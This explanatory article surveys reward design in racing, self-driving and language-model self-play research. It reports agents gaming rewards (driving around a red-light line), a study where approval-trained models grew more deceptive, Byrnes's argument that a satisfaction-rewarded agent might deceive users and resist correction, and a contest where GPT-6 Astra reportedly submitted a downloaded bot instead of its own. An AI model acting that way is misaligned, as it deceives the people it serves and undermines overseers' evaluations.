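The developers trained GT Sophy against a mix of agents from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers. When they trained it only against the built-in drivers, it became too aggressive, and when they used an aggressive opponent, it became less competitive. Its behavior therefore depended on its opponents as well as the penalties.

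Learning some skills also depends on how an opponent drives. To make a slingshot pass, a driver uses the reduced air resistance behind a rival to catch up, then pulls out to pass. If the rival always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left. With advice from a retired competitive driver, the developers set up such situations and used simple controllers to make rivals take particular lines.

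On 2 July 2021, GT Sophy beat three top drivers in time trials, but a team of four copies lost to four leading Japanese drivers by 86 points to 70. In the rematch on 21 October, the copies won by 104 to 52. By then the developers had enlarged the network, adjusted the rewards and improved the training and the mix of opponents, so we can't tell from the scores which change mattered. In the October race at Sarthe, GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

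People also shaped the agent's behaviour after training. A committee chose the versions that seemed both competitive and well behaved from thousands that had been saved, and test drivers raced against the finalists. At Sarthe, the team used one policy for the crowded start and switched to a slightly more competitive one after 2,100 metres. Even so, the leading car collided with a human driver at the first set of bends and fell to last place, but it recovered and won.

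*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Sony AI agent, trained for Gran Turismo 7, that drives from a camera view and readings of its own motion. Its reward gives progress a weight of 1, distance gained on a rival 3 and any contact with another car −6. If distances are in metres, as they were for GT Sophy, a bump that sets one rival back by two metres offsets the penalty for one step of contact, not counting a further penalty based on the difference in speed. Touching a barrier also brings a penalty, because cars can use barriers to change direction quickly.

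The agent that Lee and colleagues tested started last of 20 cars and consistently won by larger margins than a human champion did. They measured sportsmanship as the total time in contact with other cars, including contact the other cars caused. In training and in these races, the agent faced only the game's built-in drivers, and GT Sophy's experiments suggest caution about how such an agent would treat human drivers.

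### Driving without human examples

In ordinary traffic, drivers have different destinations and usually do better if they cooperate. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained an agent for such traffic in a simulator called Gigaflow. The agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. One network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, with up to 150 of them sharing a map.

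The developers used no recordings of human driving, but they did write a detailed reward. These are some of its terms:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Colliding | −(0 to 3), and a further −0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −(0 to 1) |
| Exceeding a comfort limit on acceleration or jerk | −(0 to 0.1) per step |

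Where the table gives a range, the simulator picked a value at random for each driver in each episode. The network received its own driver's values as inputs but not the other drivers' values. It therefore learned a range of driving styles and had to cope with neighbours who might be careful or reckless. Some drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and others braked without warning, which gave the agent practice with the kinds of mistakes that had troubled GT Sophy.

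After enough training, cars took turns when two lanes merged, worked their way through crowded roundabouts and sometimes resolved gridlock. In one test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a motorway. After a billion recorded steps of training, only the cars on the right got through. After 100 billion steps, or about 90 million kilometres, every car got through. The reward had no term for letting another car go first. Drivers learned to do so at least partly because forcing their way through risked a collision penalty and because they adapted to one another's behaviour.

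The same agent then took three standard driving tests without further training:

| Test | Best earlier score | Gigaflow agent |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (Longest6 routes) | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | At most 94.3 | 99.2 |

The scores are out of 100, and the Waymax score is the developers' own combination of progress and safety. They are strong evidence that the agent can handle unfamiliar traffic, with two reservations. First, the agent trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. Second, although nuPlan and Waymax recreate recorded scenes from real roads, a formula for keeping a safe distance controlled the other cars in these tests, so the agent did not have to negotiate with people.

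In a separate test, the agent averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police, but the comparison is weak evidence of how the agent would perform on real roads. Every car in the simulation used the same policy with cautious settings, and the developers had reduced the random disturbances to the cars' movements.

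### Why the red lights were short

The Gigaflow developers limited red lights to 10 seconds during training, because an agent that discounts later rewards can do better by running a long light than by waiting. The discount factor was 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds. Suppose a driver expects rewards worth 2 from the rest of its journey and would be penalized 0.5 for running the light. Waiting 10 seconds reduces the value of the journey by about 3 percent, or 0.07, so it is better to stop. A two-minute wait would reduce it by 33 percent, or 0.66, so running the light would be better.

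The agent also waited at much longer red lights in the benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute this to the agent being reactive. It had no memory, so it couldn't tell how long it had been waiting. Stopping had always been worthwhile in training, so it stopped even where a calculation with the same rewards might have favoured going.

### Which traffic rules emerged

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their networks had about a tenth as many weights as Gigaflow's and were trained on far less driving. The agents scored much lower on CARLA, but the researchers examined the failures closely.

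The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. In most of the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which was an offence in the CARLA test but carried no penalty in training.

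The agents received no penalty for stop sign violations. In 62 percent of 117 violations, the junction was empty or the agent had no need to give way. In another 24 percent, the agent gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14 percent, it drove on and created a dangerous situation. The agents had mostly learned to avoid collisions at junctions, because collisions affected their reward, without learning the stop sign rule.

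A further test measured separately whether the agents avoided crashing and whether they followed a human convention. In 63 scenes, one agent approached on a main road and another on a side road, where a line required it to give way. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59 percent of the time. Hiding the line from the agents changed who went first in only one scene. The two copies could work out who went first, but a human driver on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait.

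The Tartu experiment also measured how the size of a penalty affected behaviour. The simulator gave each driver a collision weight between 0 and 1. About 19 percent of random pairs should include a driver with a weight below 0.1, but 49 percent of collisions involved one. Drivers with a very low weight on the penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising that weight above 0.25 made no further difference. The bump example predicts this once a penalty exceeds anything the driver could gain. Collisions are harder to prevent by raising one driver's penalty because they also depend on the other driver's weight.

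### Thirty minutes of human driving

Developers can add more penalties, but some customs are hard to express as a formula. Sisask and colleagues, for example, had not found a general way to determine whether a car had given way. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used human examples instead. Its agents received +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. During self-play, they also received a penalty for departing from the behaviour of a network that imitated human drivers, much as the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus was kept close to human play.

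In tests, the agents drove among recorded human traffic. Agents trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1 percent of scenes, compared with 0.7 percent for agents trained with 30 minutes of human recordings. The recordings also reduced the number of severe collisions, those with a speed change above 15 miles per hour, from about 50 to about one in 10,000 scenes. Agents trained with the recordings kept larger gaps, gave way more often and took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for the others.

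The improvement hardly changed the agent's overall success rate because, with 30 minutes of data, the agent left the road in 1.4 percent of scenes, up from 0.6 percent. The recorded drivers also couldn't react to the agent, so the test is an imperfect substitute for driving among people.

Researchers disagree about how much human data to use. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving as the anchor, because agents that only maximise reward may be unpredictable to people. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation can tie an agent to the recorded behaviour and limit what it discovers. Like *TerraZero*, *SHRED* (2026) trains without human examples, but it gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards and ways of moving. More realistic road users may improve training, but they will not necessarily settle on human customs.

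### Penalties and prohibitions

Training with a penalty teaches an agent when breaking a rule is worth the lost reward. The Tartu drivers found a way to avoid the red-light penalty without stopping. A developer who wants a firm limit can add a check outside the learned policy. PlusAI (2026), which makes software for self-driving lorries, describes a design in which a planner proposes several paths and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions and violations of other basic constraints before the lorry follows one.

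Such a check can reject a path regardless of its expected reward. But it enforces only the constraints its designers wrote, and it depends on accurate information about the road. A check for collisions alone would still let a car drive around a red light through an empty oncoming lane.

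## Language models trained by playing games

The agents described so far each learned a single game or task. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, has learned from a vast amount of text before it plays any games, so it can already explain the rules of poker. It writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens are its policy. Researchers train language models on games mainly to find out whether they get better at other tasks, such as mathematics.

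### A match written as text

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on three small games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker, and a negotiation in which two players trade resources that they value differently. On each turn, a program prompts the model with a written description of the position and which player it is. The model writes its reasoning and then its move. The program updates the game and prompts the same model to play the other side. The players receive a reward only when the game ends, with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, or 0 for both in a draw.

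The learning rule is close to the one that AlphaGo used in 2016. For each player in each game,

change in weights ∝ (R − b) × (sum over that player's responses of the gradient of log p(response))

where R is the result and b is a baseline, an estimate of the result to expect. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so log p(response) is a sum over tokens. If a player wrote four responses of 300 tokens each, one result pushes all 1,200 choices in the same direction, and the reasoning gets the same credit or blame as the moves. SPIRAL has no value function to separate a good turn from a bad one.

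### Why each role needs its own baseline

With one model playing both sides, the two results always add up to zero, so a single baseline for all players would settle at 0. But many games favour one side. Suppose that the player who moves first wins nine games in ten. That player's average reward is +0.8 and the other's is −0.8. The table compares the two ways of calculating R − b:

| Result | Share of that player's games | Single baseline | Baseline for each role |
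|---|---|---|---|
| First player wins | 90% | +1 | +0.2 |
| First player loses | 10% | −1 | −1.8 |
| Second player wins | 10% | +1 | +1.8 |
| Second player loses | 90% | −1 | −0.2 |

With a single baseline, the algorithm nearly always reinforces what the first player wrote and discourages what the second player wrote, however well either played. These effects cancel out on average but add noise. Using a separate baseline for each player reduces the average squared size of the signal from 1 to 0.36.

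Liu and colleagues call their version role-conditioned advantage estimation. It keeps a running average for each role in each game, and after every game it applies the rule

new b = α × old b + (1 − α) × R

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. When they left this out, the model stopped reasoning within 100 to 200 updates. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to little more than a bare move such as "bet", and its average on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 percent. With the separate baselines, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the average rose from 40 to 47 percent. Liu and colleagues blame the noise in the gradient. A model that has almost stopped writing out its reasoning also has few chances to discover that reasoning helps, the same trap that kept OpenAI Five's heroes away from Roshan.

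### Scores on reasoning tests

After 400 updates, Liu and colleagues gave the models eight tests, six of them in mathematics and none involving the games. They compared self-play with imitation of 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Model | Before training | After imitating a larger model's games | After self-play on three games |
|---|---|---|---|
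| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

This looks like much broader transfer than in hide-and-seek, where practice at building shelters hardly helped with new building tasks. But the gains vary greatly. The first three models gained 8 to 10.5 points. They are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little training in answering questions. The last two had already received such training, and they gained 2.0 and 1.4 points.

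One explanation is that the games taught the base models to reason at length and finish with a clear answer, which they could already do but often didn't. Some of the scores are consistent with this. Before training, Octothinker scored 22 percent on a science test with four options per question, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The smaller Qwen model won 0.2 percent of its games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at Pig Dice, a simple dice game it never trained on. After training on any one of the three games, it won at least 97 percent. A model that loses almost every game of dice is probably failing to produce usable moves, and almost any practice could correct that.

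A very simple game was enough to produce most of the improvement. Training on Kuhn poker alone, which uses only three cards, raised the smaller Qwen model's score to 43.4, a gain of 9.4 points compared with the full 10.5.

Liu and colleagues suggest instead that particular ways of reasoning carry over from the games. In one poker example, the model holds the lowest card and faces a bet. It works out that calling would lose two chips and folding only one, so it folds. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4.1, to look for such patterns in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the game-trained model considered cases one by one in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of solutions. The same habits occur in both places, but the model may not have learned them from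 the games, since working through cases is also common in the mathematical text it had read.

### Practice against a fixed opponent

Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that didn't learn. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Models trained against Mistral Small 3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved at first and then levelled off, and they gained less on the reasoning tests than models trained by self-play.

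| Updates | Win rate against Gemini, when training against Gemini | Win rate against its own version from 16 updates earlier, in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Self-play provided even matches, which teach most, from the start, while the model that faced Gemini began by losing every game.

Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate against Gemini as exploitation of a static opponent, and the steady 50 to 52 percent in self-play as continued learning. The win rates alone can't support this, because a model that was getting better would also win more often against Gemini, and a model that had stopped improving would still win half its games against itself. The reasoning scores are better evidence for self-play.

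The Qwen model trained on all three of SPIRAL's games won 59.5 percent of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games, three of them new to it. An ordinary instruction-trained model without SPIRAL's training won 57.6 percent.

### GameSmith

Three games offer little variety, and writing more by hand is slow. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) uses language models to write them. A designer model writes the rules in ordinary language, and an engineer model turns them into code by filling in parts of a template, such as the code that determines which moves are legal and who has won. The engineer can't change the parts of the template that assign rewards and hide private information, so a faulty game can't reward both players for winning.

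A program may run without errors but implement the game's rules incorrectly. To catch this, a model from a different family writes its own version from the same rules, without seeing the first program. The system then plays both versions with the same random numbers and moves, and rejects the game if any outcome differs. Other tests check that games end, that hidden information stays hidden and that a new game isn't a copy of an old one.

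The procedure added 26 games to SPIRAL's three. Li and colleagues then varied these 29 games to get 336 versions. Some versions change the rules, for example by forbidding the centre square on the first move of noughts and crosses. Some enlarge the board, and others change only the text description.

With so many versions, a separate running average for each becomes unreliable, because the model seldom returns to the same one. Li and colleagues therefore combine two estimates of the expected result:

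b = (K × batch average + κ × prediction) / (K + κ)

CRAB's baseline combines a batch average with a prediction. The average comes from the K other recent plays of the same version from the same side. The prediction comes from a simple formula fitted to results across all the games, and κ (kappa) sets how much the prediction counts. K and κ were usually both 4 in the main runs. With those settings, if the four other plays averaged +0.5 and the formula predicted +0.1, the baseline would be +0.3. CRAB also subtracts a rough value for each position, so unlike SPIRAL, it can treat turns within a game differently.

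Training had two stages. The model first imitated Qwen3-32B playing the games against itself, then learned from its own self-play. Li and colleagues tested it on 13 sets of questions in mathematics, general knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects. For comparison, they had other copies imitate the same large model on SPIRAL's games alone, or on reasoning problems that weren't games, with equal amounts of text:

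| Model | Before | Imitation: non-game problems | Imitation: SPIRAL's games | Imitation: GameSmith's games | GameSmith's games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. For the smaller Qwen model, copying the larger one added 17.0 points, while learning from wins and losses in self-play added 2.4. For GLM-4, self-play added 0.3. When Li and colleagues deleted the larger model's reasoning and kept its moves, the smaller Qwen model's score fell to 28.8, far below where it started. The smaller model therefore benefited from copying the written reasoning, which the larger model had learned to produce before it played these games.

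More varied games did raise the average, from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23, when the number of recorded games was held constant. The largest gain came between four and eight families. Adding more recordings from all 29 families stopped helping after about 1,000. Li and colleagues cite other 2026 work by Zeng and colleagues, which also found that new training environments improved generalisation more reliably than extra computation on a fixed set.

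The improvement was largest on tests that resembled the games. After imitation, the smaller Qwen model had gained 28.5 points in logic, 18.9 in tracking objects, 13.2 in mathematics and 6.7 in knowledge. Mistral-Nemo is the main exception to the overall result, because it learned more than twice as much from the non-game problems as from the games.

### Improvement under random rewards

A higher test score after training doesn't prove that the rewards taught the model anything. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with random rewards. Its score on a standard set of problems rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards depended on correct answers. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama.

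This is puzzling because, under the policy gradient, a reward unrelated to what the model wrote should not change the model on average. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to the limit on probability changes that PPO also uses. The limit holds back rare choices most, so even random rewards can make a model's common habits more common. This Qwen model already solved many problems by writing code without running it, and it did better on those problems. Training raised the share of such answers from 65 to more than 90 percent.

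SPIRAL's biggest gains were also on Qwen models, so the objection applies to it. Liu and colleagues reply that training against random opponents, which they regard as a source of partly random rewards, produced no improvement, and that training against fixed opponents produced less than self-play. This is some evidence against the objection, but random opponents are an imperfect control because a model that plays well still beats them more often, and if it wins nearly every time it gets almost no learning signal. A closer test would keep the self-play games but assign the winner by coin toss. SPIRAL's learning rule, as Liu and colleagues write it, also lacks the limit that Shao and colleagues consider the cause.

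Self-play has also improved models outside the Qwen family, which answers part of the objection. Octothinker, a Llama model trained further on mathematical text, gained 8.0 points from self-play, while Llama itself gained 2.0. In GameSmith, self-play added 0.9 points to Mistral-Nemo and 0.3 to GLM-4, though these models had already been trained to imitate the larger one. But the gains have been large only in base models trained on a lot of mathematics. This pattern is more consistent with self-play drawing out an existing ability than teaching a new one.

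GameSmith's comparison with non-game data shows that games can supply examples at least as useful as ordinary problems on three of the four models, without anyone having to write the answers. It can't show that competition is what makes the examples useful either, because the models learned from both sets by imitation.

### The argument over learning from experience

These experiments are relevant to a disagreement about how much AI can learn from human examples. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that models trained on human data are running out of good material and can't go beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn mainly by acting over long periods, with rewards that come from consequences in the world, because a person who judges a plan before it is tried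 can reward only ideas they already appreciate. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million of its own.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that games were an easier case because a game has fixed rules and one exact reward, while most real problems have many goals that are hard to define. They propose letting a user state a goal in general terms and having the system use the user's satisfaction to learn which measurements to reward, such as heart rate or exam results.

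Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). His objection concerns what such an agent would aim for, not whether it could become capable. An agent rewarded for a user's satisfaction might learn to deceive or pressure the user into reporting that they are satisfied. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a faulty reward as problems appear, but Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable agent would have reason to stop them.

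Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has a different complaint, about credit assignment. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared learning from final results to "sucking supervision through a straw".

SPIRAL gives Silver and Sutton some support, because its models learned more from their own games than from copying a stronger player. GameSmith gives more support to those who stress learning from examples, human or otherwise, because most of the improvement came from imitation. Neither study tested learning without human data, since every model had first been trained on human writing and the tests measured knowledge and methods that people already have.

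### Competing for an audience

A model can win at noughts and crosses only by playing better, but when an audience picks the winner, it may also win by making false claims. El and Zou (2025) studied this in *Moloch's Bargain* with models that wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for candidates and social media posts about news stories. The models competed with different messages about the same subject. Another language model played readers with different backgrounds, who commented on the messages and chose between them.

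El and Zou then trained the models on these choices. In one method, a model learned to imitate the winning messages. In the other, it also learned to predict the readers' comments. Separate checks, again by a language model, looked for claims that the product description, the candidate's record or the news story didn't support. El and Zou highlight these changes:

| Task | Gain in success | Change in conduct |
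|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The models became less truthful despite instructions to stay truthful. Training did not penalize invented details, which sometimes won over a reader, just as it does not penalize a racing agent for bumping other cars if the reward ignores contact. This can happen without any intention to mislead. If messages with exaggerations win slightly more often, training a model to imitate the winners makes exaggeration more common.

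The percentages are relative, so the rise of 188.6 percent means that disinformation almost tripled, but it could still be rare. A larger limitation is that the simulated readers couldn't return a disappointing product, check a claim elsewhere or remember who had misled them, as real customers and voters sometimes do. Their preferences may also differ from people's. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can erode honesty when dishonesty has no consequences, but weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real market. It also doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because a model trained to raise its own approval score without a rival might change in the same way.

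### GPT-6 Astra in a StarCraft contest

In October 2026, a language model responded to losing without undergoing any training. Kai McPheeters runs StarSkirmish, a contest in which language models write programs, called bots, that play StarCraft: Brood War. According to *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), each model has an hour to write a bot in C++. It can play practice games against bots at five strength levels and read a transcript of each game, which includes the timing of buildings and summaries of fights and resources. It then revises its code.

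On 2 October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was competing against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and *Pluto*, the self-trained bot described earlier. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra struggled for much of the day, then downloaded Stardust, a leading bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen created in 2020, and used it instead of its own. McPheeters posted that he was restoring GPT-6 Astra's earlier code "so its not contaminated" and letting the model continue.

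The organiser's post doesn't mention frustration. In Kotzer's article, the word comes from the headline and from a spectator, Rod Breslau. A French account, *GPT-6 Astra d'OpenAI, frustré de perdre à StarCraft, décide de tricher*, adds that the model was reportedly frustrated at facing the second-hardest level of practice opponents. Whether the model broke an explicit rule is also less clear than the headlines suggest. Kicevski (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival*, points out that the task was to build a bot, not import one. In the published description, McPheeters says that each model writes a bot but doesn't specifically ban downloading one.

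GPT-6 Astra's weights did not change during the contest. It received its losses as text and responded by changing its program, whereas AlphaStar's losses changed the probabilities of its future actions. The contest therefore would not have made the model itself more or less likely to copy a bot in a later session. Its earlier training may have made such shortcuts more likely, but a single incident can't establish that. Researchers would have to run the same contest many times with different models, or with versions of one model from before and after reinforcement learning, and count how often each copied a bot.

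In the next version of the benchmark, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave the models no web search or other internet access, so they could no longer copy a bot from the web. McPheeters didn't mention the incident or give a reason for the change. GPT-6 Astra came first among nine models but won only 7 percent of its games against Stardust and two other top human-written bots.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. GPT-6 Astra started playing them early in the hour, while its own bot was still losing. Unlike an agent that learns only from +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a model that reads the transcript can learn a good deal from a single defeat, for example that its army arrived too late. But the correlation may exist because better models chose harder opponents. Claude Fable 5.1 also scored about as well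 as two other leading models while practising almost entirely against weaker bots. Assigning practice opponents at random would show how much the choice of opponents affects scores.
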